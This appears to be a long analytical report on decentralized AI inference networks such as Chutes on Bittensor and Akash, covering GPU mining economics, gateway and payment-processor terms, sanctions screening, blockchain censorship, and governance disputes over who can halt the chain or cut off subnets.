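With one request at a time, the owner loses money even if the requests never stop. The card has to generate about 139 text tokens a second to break even, or 521 if electricity costs $0.30 per kilowatt-hour.

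A fast card also needs customers for most of the day. If it runs at 1,600 text tokens a second for only two hours a day, it earns about $0.59 a day after electricity, minus the cost of the power it uses while idle. At that rate, a $2,000 card would take more than nine years to pay for itself, compared with about nine months if it were always busy. Someone who already owns the card for gaming doesn't have to recover its price, but may not find $0.59 a day worth the noise.

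An owner has little control over this, because the gateway decides where to send requests. BeeNet also pays in internal credits, which are worth $0.056 per million text tokens only if the owner can spend or redeem them at full value.

### What happens when the subsidy shrinks?

Chutes' miners mostly use data-center GPUs, which have other buyers. Emissions once gave Chutes access to Nvidia's H200 for about $0.77 an hour, according to TAO Daily's *Jon Durbin Explains Chutes' Next Phase as the GPU Market Tightens*. In August 2026, an H200 typically rented for $4.47 an hour without a long contract, according to Akash Network (2026). The price of a one-year rental of the older H100 also rose, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026).

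At November's alpha price, Chutes' miners share about $32,000 a day. This would pay for about 1,700 H200s at $0.77 an hour, but only about 300 at $4.47. If the price of alpha then fell by half, the miners' daily income would pay for about 150 H200s at the higher rate.

Some miners would stay, because the same amount of alpha would be divided among fewer machines. Supply would shrink until the remaining miners could cover their costs. Those with cheap electricity or long contracts at old prices could keep operating longest. Some may keep mining at a loss because they expect alpha's price to recover.

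In May, Durbin, one of Chutes' main developers, said its GPU inventory had shrunk by about two-thirds since December. He blamed scarce and expensive GPUs and planned to raise prices and drop unprofitable models. But Chutes had also been deliberately cutting its H200s as it got rid of free traffic, so we can't tell how many miners left because mining paid too little.

A drop in the supply of GPUs can also lead to further drops. According to TAO Daily, having fewer GPUs made Chutes less reliable, which discouraged users and then investors. Because Chutes' share of new TAO depends on the price of its alpha, a loss of confidence could reduce both the value of miners' tokens and the amount of TAO supporting them.

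Akash is less exposed to this because its providers are paid mainly through customers' rent, which a fall in the token's price wouldn't remove. *Bittensor and TAO* says that since March 2026, payments for Akash leases have also caused some of its tokens to be destroyed, which offsets part of the new supply. However, Akash providers can also take their GPUs elsewhere when other customers pay more.

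Home users have fewer alternatives for a gaming card and might keep it online as long as the income exceeds the cost of electricity. A cut in subsidies would therefore probably affect the largest models first, because they need the data-center GPUs that other buyers want. Chutes could still offer those models through outside companies, but it would have to pay those companies in money they accept.

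## Can the companies that run gateways and take payments refuse a customer?

Outside companies serve some of Chutes' models and have rules for Chutes' customers. Chutes may suspend a customer if one of these companies demands it. Chutes also has its own rules, which apply equally to people who pay in tokens.

The terms that Chutes published on November 1, 2026 contradict promoters' description of the service on two points. TAO Daily's *Bittensor's Biggest Subnet Speaks Out*, based on an interview with Durbin, claims that customers can pay "without geographic restrictions" and that Chutes, by design, can't restrict access by policy or location. The article is undated and may describe older rules.

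### Chutes' own rules

A customer's contract is with Chutes Global Corp., a Delaware corporation. According to TAO Daily, a central entity coordinates the work, while independent groups of contractors handle the software, infrastructure and operations. Chutes was also starting to send its subnet's emissions to a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays contributors automatically. Withdrawals would be delayed, and important actions would need several approvals. These controls should make it harder for one person to steal the money, but they don't stop the company from closing a customer's account.

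As a US company, Chutes has to follow US sanctions. It bars anyone in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Crimea, or the self-declared Donetsk and Luhansk republics in Ukraine. It also bars people and companies on the restricted lists of the US, the EU, the UK and the UN.

According to its *Privacy Policy*, Chutes compares account holders and payment addresses with these lists, estimates customers' locations from their IP addresses, and may block proxies that hide a location. The screening is partly automated, and customers Chutes refuses can ask for a person to review the decision. The company keeps the screening records for five years.

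A new customer can start with little more than a username, and Chutes collects legal names and addresses only where the law requires it, so this screening may have few details to check against a list of names. It should still catch people who make no effort to hide, and make access harder for some who do.

If the US government gave Chutes an order like the one Anthropic received in June, to keep all foreign nationals away from a model, the company would have to start checking everyone's identity or stop serving the model. This is because Chutes doesn't routinely ask for its customers' nationality, and an IP address doesn't reveal it.

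Chutes can also suspend customers for reasons unrelated to sanctions, including failing to pay, breaking the terms, and creating "a risk" to the platform or to any person. The "risk" ground leaves the company a lot of discretion. Its long list of forbidden uses includes malware, fraud, election disinformation, weapons of mass destruction, and advice that a customer passes off as coming from a licensed doctor or lawyer. Chutes also forbids writing code to exploit a vulnerability, so a customer who turned to it for the behavior that got Fable 5 suspended would be breaking its rules too.

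Chutes would often have trouble noticing misuse because it doesn't review prompts or answers in advance and relies largely on reports from other people. If it receives a credible report about a request, it may keep the relevant records while it investigates, but if the request was end-to-end encrypted, it has no readable records to keep. It can still see details such as the account and the length of the request, which might be enough to spot someone who is overloading the service but are little help in telling whether someone is writing malware.

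A mistake in the encryption can also let a gateway read a customer's answers and refuse service because of them. Miller describes such a flaw at Venice, a gateway that resells private inference. The customer's software sends a key for encrypting the answer, but the key travels outside the encrypted part of the message, where Venice's server can change it. An insider, or someone who broke into the server, could substitute their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March missed the flaw, which a researcher known as KTibow later reported.

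### When an outside company serves the model

Chutes has stricter rules for models without a TEE label. It calls these "Standard Models" and may pass requests for them to an outside company. Customers can't use them for pornography, graphic violence, promoting gambling, or large-scale political campaigning, among other things. These restrictions apply to every Standard Model, even when one of Chutes' own miners answers the request.

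The outside company may run its own filters, which can block a prompt or alter an answer, and may keep anything they flag for up to two years. It can limit a model to certain countries. It can also require Chutes to suspend a customer from Standard Models immediately and without warning. Chutes promises to tell the customer when the law allows.

The customer may never learn which company was responsible. Chutes' *Data Processing Agreement* (2026) lets business customers ask for a list of the outside companies, but the list is confidential. Customers have no contract with these companies and agree not to bring claims against them. Customers of an ordinary host are better off in this respect because they know which company to complain to.

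This arrangement is either new or was missing from earlier descriptions. In late August, Khan (2026) wrote in the company's weekly update, *Last Week in Chutes*, that every model Chutes served ran inside a TEE with end-to-end encryption. That is no longer true under the November terms. A customer who picked Chutes in August to avoid other companies' filters would now need to check each model's label and request a TEE model by name, because automatic routing can send requests to a Standard Model.

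### Withdrawing a model

Chutes may retire any model it offers. The company says it will try to give reasonable notice before retiring a model that a customer uses regularly, but an outside company may force it to withdraw a model with little or no notice.

Chutes can remove a customer's deployment if it reasonably believes that the deployment breaks the terms or the law, or poses a risk to anyone. If Chutes dropped an open-weight model because of a government order, a customer could deploy another copy, but could expect Chutes to remove that too. To keep using the model, they would have to take the model file to another host or rent a machine.

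The miners couldn't do much to help a customer that Chutes refused, because the company's central server decides which requests reach them. Chutes has no contract with the miners, so it can't simply order them to respect its decisions about customers, but its control over requests makes such an order unnecessary.

Chutes itself depends on other companies to keep that server online. Cloud companies host its website and request-handling software, protect its network from attacks, and supply some dedicated GPUs. Chutes could move to a competitor if one of them dropped it, but customers might lose access in the meantime.

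### Are other gateways different?

Whether a refusal matters depends on the other ways into the network. The table compares the ones for which there is enough information.

| Way in | Who runs it? | Account needed? | Who or what can it refuse? | Is there a way around it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | Chutes Global Corp. | Yes | Customers, models and deployments | Other gateways resell access, but Chutes can cut them off |
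| Akash's hosted inference service | Akash Network | Yes | Unconfirmed | Yes, renting a machine on the marketplace |
| Akash's marketplace | Independent providers, matched through a blockchain | No account with a central company | Each provider can ignore an order or end a lease | Yes, another provider |
| Gonka, as designed | Any of several node operators | Unconfirmed | Each operator can turn away a request | Yes, another operator |
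| OpenRouter | OpenRouter, which Stripe agreed to buy in August | Yes | Inference providers, and probably customers | Yes, another gateway or the provider's own |

Whether Akash can refuse a customer depends on which of its two services the customer uses. The operator of the hosted service can presumably close an account, but a customer who then found a machine on the marketplace would still have access to the model, though less conveniently.

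It is unconfirmed what the gateway terms of Targon, io.net and Morpheus allow, or whether customers can bypass those gateways. Targon's use of Bittensor doesn't prove that its customers can, because the blockchain doesn't carry prompts and a customer still needs a server or miner that will accept the request.

Resellers add a second company that can refuse a customer. Lava's documentation lists 13 Chutes models that customers can use through Lava's gateway, either with Lava's keys or with their own Chutes credentials. A customer who uses Lava's keys may have no direct relationship with Chutes, and Chutes may know much less about them. But Lava can cut off that customer, and Chutes can cut off Lava and everyone who relies on Lava's keys.

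Chutes tries to extend its rules to people who reach it through other companies. Resellers need a written agreement with Chutes, and their customers are still subject to its sanctions rules and its bans on certain uses. Companies that build Chutes into their own apps must impose similar rules on their users and act promptly if Chutes reports a violation. In practice, Chutes relies on these intermediaries to know who their customers are.

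### Have gateways used these powers?

In the clearest recent case, OpenRouter disconnected three providers, apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, after HD Moore's test with planted secrets.

Phala lost most of its business overnight. Miller reports that OpenRouter had been sending it 40 to 75 billion text tokens a day in the month up to November 11, and sent nothing after that date. The loss barely affected OpenRouter, which handles about 25 trillion text tokens a day:

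75 billion / 25 trillion = 0.3%

OpenRouter had a good reason to act. The server attackers broke into was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection, and someone had reported similar problems at Phala before. A gateway that couldn't disconnect a provider would have had to keep sending customers' prompts to it. Supporters of permissionless networks who object to gateways' power need another way to protect customers in such cases.

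OpenRouter refused a supplier rather than a customer, and OpenRouter's customers could switch to another provider, often for the same open-weight model. The case is strong evidence that a gateway can quickly cut off a network's traffic, but it doesn't show how often gateways turn away individual customers.

There is no known public case of Chutes refusing a particular customer because of sanctions or what the customer was doing. That isn't strong evidence that it never has, because screening records are private and people it turned away might not want attention. An annual count of refusals, with the reasons, would be much more informative than the terms.

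The best-documented withdrawals of access on Chutes are commercial. Thousands of people lost access when it ended free use and removed several large models from its cheapest plan. TAO Daily gives reducing abuse as one reason for ending the free tiers, but money was clearly a major reason too. Users who could pay were able to continue, which a permanent ban would not have allowed, but the result was much the same for anyone without a card or tokens.

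### The federation plan

Chutes plans to make the network less dependent on one company. In August, Khan described a "federation" of service providers, including Chutes.ai. There might be one each in the United States, the UK and Singapore. Each would follow its own country's laws, and all would use the same GPUs and end-to-end encryption.

The providers would lock up stake to get access to the GPUs. Each provider's share of the locked stake would determine its share of the network's computing capacity, which it could use itself or delegate. If a government barred a provider from serving a model, that provider would stop and delegate its capacity to another that could lawfully serve it.

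Suppose the network has 1,000 GPUs, and the US, UK and Singapore providers hold 60%, 25% and 15% of the locked stake, so they control 600, 250 and 150 GPUs. The US provider uses 200 of its GPUs to serve a model that the US government then restricts. If it delegates those 200 GPUs to the Singapore provider, the Singapore provider will have 350 and can take over all serving of the model.

Delegation helps, but having a second provider matters more. If the US provider kept its 200 GPUs for other models, the Singapore provider could still serve the restricted model on its own 150, though the service would be slower or more expensive. Without the Singapore provider, the US provider would have nobody to delegate its capacity to.

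Keeping a model running in Singapore doesn't necessarily make it available to everyone. The Singapore provider might have to refuse customers from the United States, or might refuse them to avoid trouble there. US authorities might also object to the delegation itself, since a US company would be handing over computing power so that someone else could provide the service it had to stop. The plan is therefore more convincing as a way to keep a model available somewhere than to guarantee access for the people whose government restricted it.

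Adding providers in other countries would help some refused customers more than others, because it helps little if all the providers refuse for the same reason. Someone excluded only by US rules might find a provider in the UK or Singapore willing to accept them. Someone on a UN sanctions list would probably be refused in all three countries, because UN members are supposed to enforce those sanctions.

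Customers of open-weight models can already switch to an ordinary host in another country. A federation could improve on this by letting the new provider use GPUs already running the model, which would avoid a shortage when thousands of customers switched at once. But the providers would have to agree on who manages the shared machines. A second provider that still relied on Chutes' central server could lose access along with the first.

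### Which parts of the federation exist?

Chutes exists, and miners can already list more than one dispatcher in their software. Bittensor also lets people lock a subnet's alpha tokens and build up a score called "conviction" for a chosen key. Its documentation has a guide to these "conviction locks", and its command-line program has commands for locks.

Khan calls the federation's mechanism "conviction lock" as well and says the score would grow over time and unwind slowly. Someone still has to connect this blockchain score to the system that assigns requests before a provider with 15% of the locked stake can use 15% of the machines. kaijmorris, in *Conviction*, discusses the idea as a response to "rugpulls", where a project's insiders take the money and abandon it, which is a different problem from sharing computing capacity.

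It is unconfirmed whether anyone has built that connection or whether any UK or Singapore provider has joined. Chutes' November terms still describe a service run by one Delaware corporation. According to BrandingBuzz.Agency, Chutes announced a training run for an 8-billion-parameter model at the Bittensor conference in September. That summary doesn't mention the federation, but a press release can easily leave things out, so the omission is only weak evidence that little had happened.

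Khan reported that Chutes could now calculate the expected fingerprint of a TEE's software on an ordinary computer, and was finishing the checks and documentation. This would help outsiders verify what the machines run. Independent providers would need something like it before trusting GPUs that Chutes had approved.

The federation is a sensible response to depending on one company, but so far it is mostly a plan. An early test would be to switch off Chutes' central server and see whether a customer with no Chutes account could buy inference from a second provider that uses the same miners.

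### Cards and the companies behind them

Stripe processes card and bank transfer payments for Chutes. Stripe handles the full card number, while Chutes receives limited details, such as the last four digits and the expiration date, and warnings about possible fraud. A processor can decline a suspicious payment or stop working with a business.

Chutes depends on Stripe even though customers can pay in tokens. About 60% of its revenue came in ordinary money early in the year, so losing card payments could cost it more than half of its income unless those customers switched to crypto. Chutes therefore has a strong reason to follow Stripe's rules, even for customers who never pay by card.

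Stripe may now have influence over Chutes' other customers too. On August 19, it confirmed that it was buying OpenRouter. Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026) puts the price at over $7 billion, while IlSoftware.it's *Perché Stripe compra OpenRouter* (2026) puts it at over $8 billion. The companies expected to complete the deal within weeks, but whether they have is unconfirmed. OpenRouter already used Stripe's tools for invoices, taxes and fraud detection.

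If Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter goes through, Stripe will both process Chutes' card payments and own a gateway that sends Chutes requests. If Stripe then dropped Chutes, it could affect both the payments and the requests. Stripe also bought the stablecoin company Bridge for $1.1 billion in 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Stripe to buy OpenRouter*.

Stripe has shown no sign of planning to use this position against decentralized networks. Alex Atallah, OpenRouter's chief executive, says developers need "a neutral layer" for managing many models, and a gateway that excluded providers without good reason would be less useful to its customers. But a government, a bank or a card network could pressure Stripe, which could then pass that pressure on through several services at once.

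### Exchanges and stablecoins

Someone who starts with ordinary money must buy tokens from someone, usually an exchange. Large exchanges usually check customers' identities. They can see the customer's bank payment and the blockchain address to which the customer withdraws the tokens. They can refuse a purchase, freeze an account or block a withdrawal, but they lose control of the tokens once the customer moves them to a private wallet.

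Stablecoins are different because their issuers can keep control after the sale. A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount, usually one dollar. Circle and Tether, which issue the best-known dollar stablecoins, can freeze coins at a particular address so that the owner can't spend them, even with the key to the wallet. Someone who pays with stablecoins therefore depends on the issuer's permission even without using an exchange.

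No issuer redeems TAO or can freeze it in this way, although block producers could leave a transfer out of the ledger. A person who exchanged a stablecoin for TAO before the stablecoin was frozen would keep the TAO. Whether Chutes accepts stablecoins directly is unconfirmed.

### Paying with tokens

A customer who already has TAO can pay Chutes without a card processor, an exchange or a stablecoin issuer. But Chutes screens the address that sent the payment, and it can suspend the account before or after the money arrives.

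Token customers may also lose more than card customers if Chutes closes their accounts. Chutes doesn't refund crypto payments. TAO Daily reports that Chutes stakes the tokens it receives and then "burns", or permanently destroys, them, which would make them difficult to return. Suppose two customers each deposit $500, one by card and the other in TAO, and each spends $100. If Chutes then closes both accounts for its own convenience, the card customer gets $400 back, but the TAO customer gets nothing unless the law requires a refund. If Chutes closes the accounts because the customers broke the rules, both normally lose the remaining $400.

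Paying with tokens isn't anonymous either. The blockchain permanently and publicly records the addresses, amount and time of every transfer. An exchange may know who withdrew tokens to an address, and Chutes knows which account received a deposit from it. Someone with both sets of records could connect a person's identity to their Chutes account. Chutes can delete its own record linking the deposit to the account, but it can't remove the transaction from the blockchain. It advises customers who want deletable payment records to use a conventional payment method.

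The table shows where someone who already has the right tokens could still face a refusal.

| Payment point | What can it see? | What can it stop? | Does the token holder need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card processor | Card details, amount and seller | A card payment, or all card payments to a seller | No |
| Exchange | Usually the customer's identity, bank payment and withdrawal address | Purchases, and withdrawals of tokens it holds | No |
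| Stablecoin issuer | Transfers on the blockchain, and the identities of its direct customers | Transfers of coins it has frozen | Only if paying in that stablecoin |
| Chutes | The sending address, the account and its IP address | Use of the balance | Yes, for Chutes |
| Akash's escrow | The deposit and lease, which are public | Payment after the deposit runs out | Yes, for Akash's marketplace |

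Akash's marketplace comes closest to letting a token holder pay without a company's approval, because the blockchain holds the deposit and pays the machine's owner. The customer still needs a provider to accept the order and block producers to include the transaction.

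## Could validators, token holders or core developers cut someone off?

On Bittensor, two small groups hold the strongest powers over the blockchain. The Rao Foundation, which develops the blockchain, runs the computers that produce its blocks. A three-member group called the Triumvirate can pause the chain or change its software if two members agree. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, this was still the case in early October 2026, and token holders had no vote.

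These powers affect Chutes' customers less than one might expect, because Chutes accepts cards and the blockchain doesn't carry prompts.

| Power | Who holds it on Bittensor? | Whom does it reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a miner at zero | Validators with more than half of the stake on a subnet | One node operator |
| Leaving out a transaction | Block producers | One customer or node operator, but only for dealings on the blockchain |
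| Halting the chain | The Triumvirate, or whoever runs the block producers | Everyone who needs to make a transaction |
| Changing the software | Any two members of the Triumvirate | One address, one subnet or everyone |
| Ending a subnet's supply of new TAO | Any two members of the Triumvirate | One subnet, and its miners indirectly |

None of these powers is aimed at a particular model, but some could effectively cut one off. If Chutes stopped counting requests for one model toward miners' scores, miners would earn nothing for running it and would probably load another.

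### Scores and stake

A single validator can't do much to a miner by scoring it at zero, because Yuma Consensus follows the majority of the stake. If the majority agrees, the miner earns nothing and may lose its place on the subnet. The owner can still take its GPUs to another network. Customers probably wouldn't notice, since Chutes' server would send their requests to a different miner.

FalconX reported that on May 1, 2026, 49.6% of all TAO was staked on "root", a general pool that isn't tied to one subnet, and 21.3% was staked in subnets. The second-largest validator on root was the crypto exchange Kraken, probably because it stakes tokens for its customers. But alpha counts for more than staked TAO in scoring, so someone with a lot of Chutes' alpha may have more influence over its miners than a larger holder of TAO. Individual validators' shares are unconfirmed, so we can't tell how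 few validators would make up a majority on Chutes.

Token holders can also end a subnet by selling its tokens. Bittensor has room for 128 subnets. When all the places are taken and someone registers another subnet, the blockchain removes the one with the lowest average token price, excluding subnets in their first four months. It converts the removed subnet's tokens back to TAO and returns it to the holders. Chutes is in little danger of this while its token is among the most valuable.

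### How long can block producers delay a payment?

Suppose that a share *c* of block producers refuse to include a customer's transaction, and that the blockchain picks a producer at random for each block. The chance that the next producer is willing is 1 − *c*, so the average wait is:

1 / (1 − c) blocks

A few willing block producers are enough to get a transaction through eventually. If half of the producers refuse to include it, it takes two blocks on average. If 90% refuse, it takes ten, or two minutes on Bittensor, which adds a block every 12 seconds. Even if 99% refuse, the average wait is only 20 minutes. Some transactions would take longer than average. With 90% refusing, there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that a transaction is still waiting after 20 blocks.

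This changes if the refusing producers also reject other producers' blocks that contain the transaction. Bittensor's *Chain consensus* explains that a block becomes irreversible once more than two-thirds of the producers' voting weight supports it. Producers with that much weight could ignore any block containing the transaction and build a permanent ledger without it. A group with only a third could withhold its votes to stop such a block from becoming irreversible, but this could also stall the chain for everyone else.

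The formula implies little protection for Bittensor's users. Anyone can run a computer that checks the ledger and passes transactions along, but only approved producers can add blocks, and the Rao Foundation runs those producers. If the foundation refused someone's transactions, *c* would be 100% and they would never go through. It is unconfirmed whether the foundation has ever refused a particular person's transactions.

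A refused customer could still spend any balance they already had with Chutes, or pay by card. They could also pay from a new address that the block producers didn't recognize, if they could fund it without using the old one. Refusal would hurt a miner more, because it needs the blockchain to register and to sell the alpha it earns.

### Tornado Cash on Ethereum

Ethereum is a better test of the formula because it has many independent block producers. In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes people's coins to hide where they came from. Many of the businesses that assemble Ethereum's blocks then left out Tornado Cash transactions. Courts later considered whether the Treasury had the power to impose the sanctions.

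In *Blockchain Censorship* (2023), Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues attributed 46% of Ethereum's blocks to parties that intended to comply with the sanctions. They found that the affected transactions took 85% longer on average. The formula predicts almost exactly that:

1 / (1 − 0.46) = 1.85

This is partly luck, since the share of refusing producers changed over time and other things affect how long a transaction takes. It is still good evidence that partial refusal causes short delays. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so the extra wait was usually well under a minute. The refusing producers kept the transactions out of their own blocks but accepted other producers' blocks that included them, so Tornado Cash kept working.

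A delay like that would hardly matter to someone buying inference, who might make one deposit a month. The same government pressure would have a much larger effect on Bittensor, because only one foundation would need to comply.

### Two signatures

The Triumvirate has the broadest power over the software because its members hold the keys to "sudo", which is unrestricted administrative access to the blockchain. They could approve an upgrade that freezes an address, removes a subnet or replaces the block producers. But an upgrade couldn't delete a model file from a miner's disk or disconnect Chutes' central server from the internet.

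According to Bittensor's *Governance*, the three keys belong to the Opentensor Foundation, which ran Bittensor in its early years. Blockworks describes the members as the foundation's employees, but the foundation hasn't published their names, so customers can't tell which countries' courts could order them to act, or whether two of them live in the same country.

According to an older version of its documentation, Bittensor used to have another check. The largest validators formed a Senate, and more than half of its members had to approve a proposal before a member of the Triumvirate could carry it out. By July 2026, Bittensor had removed the Senate's voting system from the software but had not put the planned replacement into use.

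On many blockchains, people who run nodes can resist an upgrade by refusing to install it. Bittensor stores its rules on the chain itself, so most upgrades take effect without node operators installing anything (Arbos, 2026, *The V431 Upgrade*). People who object have to leave and run their own version of the chain, which they can do because the code is open source. But that version would be worth little unless miners, validators and exchanges moved to it too.

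Outsiders can check what the Triumvirate is installing. Rao Foundation's *Runtime 448 (proposed)*, from August 2026, describes two approvals, one from an automated build system and one from the Triumvirate. Anyone can build the software from the published code and compare the result byte for byte with the version being installed. This makes it hard to slip in a hidden change, but it doesn't help someone who objects to a change they can see.

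### The July 2024 halt

Bittensor's operators have already halted the chain. On May 22, 2024, an attacker uploaded a fake version of Bittensor's software, with code for stealing users' wallets, to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. On July 2, the attacker began emptying the wallets and took about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million.

The Opentensor Foundation stopped transactions on the Bittensor chain within 35 minutes of the first theft. According to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem*, the thefts began at 7:06 p.m. UTC, and the foundation noticed unusual transfers at 7:26. At 7:41 it put the block producers behind a firewall, so that no other computers could connect to them, and switched the chain to "safe mode". The producers kept making blocks, but without any transactions in them (Rekt News, 2024).

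The halt stopped every holder from moving TAO, not just the thief. That was probably the right decision, since the foundation couldn't yet tell which wallets were at risk. On a chain with hundreds of independent producers, the thief might have been able to keep stealing for hours.

Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024) describes a more targeted response that followed. The company and the team behind wTAO, a version of TAO for use on other blockchains, trapped some of the stolen funds and blocked the attacker from using the bridge that moves tokens between the chains. They targeted one user, without the Triumvirate changing the blockchain's rules.

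If the chain halted today, Chutes' server could probably keep sending prompts to miners for a while, because that traffic doesn't use the blockchain. Customers couldn't deposit TAO, validators couldn't submit scores, and miners would receive no new tokens. A halt of a few hours would be a nuisance, but one of several weeks could drive away miners who need to sell tokens to pay for their servers. Chutes could use its revenue from card payments to keep some of them.

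The halt also showed that one organization could stop every transaction on Bittensor in minutes. When co-founder Jacob Steeves, known as Const, stepped down as head of the Opentensor Foundation in February 2026, he argued that Bittensor can't claim to be unstoppable while a small group controls its chain, according to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search*. He planned to spread the block producers among other parties within six months.

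### The Covenant AI dispute

Two months later, on April 9, Sam Dare announced that his company, Covenant AI, was leaving Bittensor. Covenant AI was one of the network's best-known developers. Dare accused Steeves of still being in charge and called Bittensor's governance "decentralization theatre". Covenant AI ran three subnets, Templar, Grail and Basilica, and had used Templar to train a 72-billion-parameter model on machines belonging to more than 70 contributors.

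According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare claimed that Steeves controlled the Triumvirate and changed the network whenever he liked. Dare also alleged that Steeves had suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets, taken away its power to moderate its own chat channels, shut down its subnet infrastructure, and sold large amounts of tokens to pressure the company.

Steeves replied the next day, "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions", according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because the subnets weren't running and were withholding nearly all of their miners' pay. He put the sales at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He also said he had briefly stopped Dare from deleting other people's criticism in a chat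 channel. He didn't respond to the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate.

Both men's accounts of the emissions could describe the same events. Under the staking-based rules at the time, Steeves would have reduced Covenant's emissions by selling his tokens, without using any special powers. Even a small sale could matter for a subnet with few other buyers, if it pushed withdrawals above new stakes. However, the blockchain averaged these flows over about 87 days, which would soften the effect of one sale.

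The software's history also supports Steeves's denial in a narrow sense. NewReleases, a site that tracks software updates, lists controls for turning a subnet's emissions on and off in an upgrade dated May 27, seven weeks after the dispute. Steeves therefore probably had no built-in way to turn off a subnet's emissions in April. The Triumvirate could have changed the software to do the same thing, but it is unconfirmed whether anyone has found such a change in the ledger.

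The ledger contains more evidence about who controls upgrades, because it records which keys signed each one and when. On the day of Dare's announcement, a new site, Tao Papers, published an analysis of these records along with internal documents. According to the crypto news outlet Unchained, the main finding is that 38 of 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure that Steeves controlled. The other signers supposedly approved them within minutes and without public discussion.

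Anyone can check when the signatures were made, but connecting the keys to Steeves takes evidence from outside the ledger, and no independent confirmation of the 38 has turned up. Fast approval also doesn't prove that the other signers were obeying him, since they might have discussed the upgrades privately first. But it would be typical of a small team working together, not of three people independently checking one another.

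FalconX concluded that Steeves had "dispelled" many of the allegations, which is too generous because he left the most important one unanswered. FalconX also discloses that the report's author owns a company that would benefit from greater interest in Bittensor. Covenant may also have had a motive, since Steeves alleged that it wanted to raise money for a separate venture.

Covenant's departure hurt people who held its subnets' tokens. The company sold all of its own tokens, and prices fell by as much as 40% almost instantly. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours. A subnet's owner can do a lot of damage by leaving, although other people soon began a new training project on the old Templar subnet.

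### The emission switch

In May, Steeves announced that Bittensor would start blocking emissions to some subnets. Targets included subnets that permanently withheld all of their miners' pay and subnets that showed little activity and exploited the emission rules, according to TAO Daily's *Bittensor Will Start Blocking Emissions on Bad-Actor Subnets Next Week*. Decisions would be made case by case, and the arrangement would be temporary.

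Bittensor had planned to give each subnet's owner a switch for their own emissions, but the May upgrade reserved it for the Triumvirate. Two days earlier, unconst (2026) had proposed this restriction in *Restrict sudo_set_subnet_emission_enabled to root origin*, but the upgrade included another developer's version of the same change.

Bittensor's *subnet_emission_enabled* says the switch only stops new TAO and alpha from entering the subnet's pool. Miners and validators still receive their usual alpha, but miners then have to sell it into a pool that gets no new TAO from the network.

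The effect on Chutes would be gradual. Its pool held about $35 million in TAO in late November, and its miners receive about 1.08 million alpha a year if they get the standard share. Suppose the pool holds an equal value of alpha, about 3.23 million, and sets prices with the common rule that the two quantities multiplied together stay constant. If miners sold a year's alpha and nobody bought any, the price would change by this factor:

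(3.23 / (3.23 + 1.08))² = 0.56

The price would fall by about 44% over the year. Sales by validators and the subnet's owner would push it lower, and new buyers would push it up. News that the Triumvirate had switched off Chutes' emissions might cause a faster fall, as Covenant's announcement did.

The Triumvirate's members have used the switch. *Bittensor Cleans House*, a news report, describes reviews every Monday that had paused emissions to more than 50 subnets. The reasons included missing code and having no miners, which are sensible reasons to stop paying a project, and subnets could return once they fixed the problem. There is no sign that anyone has used the switch against a subnet because of the models it serves, but the software would allow it.

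Travis Millott, a Bittensor commentator, agreed with the criteria but asked whether the temporary power would become permanent, according to TAO Daily's *Why Tao Templar Believes Bittensor’s Governance Evolution Matters*. The power was still in place six months later. Only holders of the sudo key could switch a subnet's emissions on or off, according to Bittensor's *set-subnet-emission-enabled* as it stood on November 30. One improvement was that new subnets started with emissions on by late November, whereas in July they started with emissions off and each had to wait for the Triumvirate's approval.

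### Taking over a subnet

The clearest change since the dispute is that owners can now lose their subnets. Since July, anyone with enough conviction (the locked-token score that Chutes wants to use for its federation) has been able to take over a subnet more than a year old, along with the owner's share of emissions. At first, all lockers' combined conviction had to reach 10% of the subnet's alpha. In August, Bittensor made takeovers more expensive by requiring one key to reach 18% by itself.

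Conviction grows slowly for a challenger. With a permanent lock, it approaches the amount locked along this curve, where *t* is the number of days and 43 is the time constant that Arbos gave in July:

conviction = amount locked × (1 − e^(−t/43))

Someone who locked 25% of the alpha would reach 18% in about 55 days if the other amounts stayed the same, but someone who locked exactly 18% would never quite reach it. The current owner has an advantage because alpha locked in support of the owner's key counts in full right away.

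At November's price, 18% of Chutes' 6.51 million alpha was worth about $12.7 million, and buying that much would raise the price. The buyer would control the subnet's settings and receive the owner's share of its emissions. The company would keep Chutes' website, central server and customer accounts, so it could still serve customers, but it would need another way to pay its miners.

### The plan to replace the Triumvirate's powers

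Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) sets out a new system in which the Triumvirate would no longer act alone. Up to 20 selected people could propose changes. The Triumvirate would have seven days to vote, and a proposal would need two of its three votes. The proposal would then go to as many as 32 reviewers: 16 large stakeholders and 16 owners of leading subnets.

The reviewers would have between one and two days to object. A proposal would take effect unless at least 51% of them voted against it, which means 17 votes if all 32 seats belong to different people. Reviewers who didn't vote would in effect be letting the proposal pass. If 75% voted in favor, it would take effect immediately.

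This would let large stakeholders and subnet owners stop a harmful upgrade. It would do less for people who want a change that the Triumvirate opposes, because two of its members could reject any proposal, including one to replace them.

The plan is also late. In May, Steeves expected the new system that summer, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. On November 11, Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order* didn't list it as completed or upcoming. Control of block production hasn't changed within six months either. Bittensor now expects to let stakeholders choose the block producers within about a year, and in June Steeves set a target of around December 2027 for full decentralization. These delays don't prove that he is unwilling to give up control, since a mistake in this part of the software could let someone seize the whole network.

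### Akash

Akash divides these powers among more people. As on many blockchains, token holders choose the block producers by staking with them. Holders also vote on upgrades in proportion to their stake, and a producer normally votes on behalf of supporters who don't vote themselves. The producers then have to install the new version. A few large holders or producers could still dominate, and the current concentration of Akash's stake is unconfirmed.

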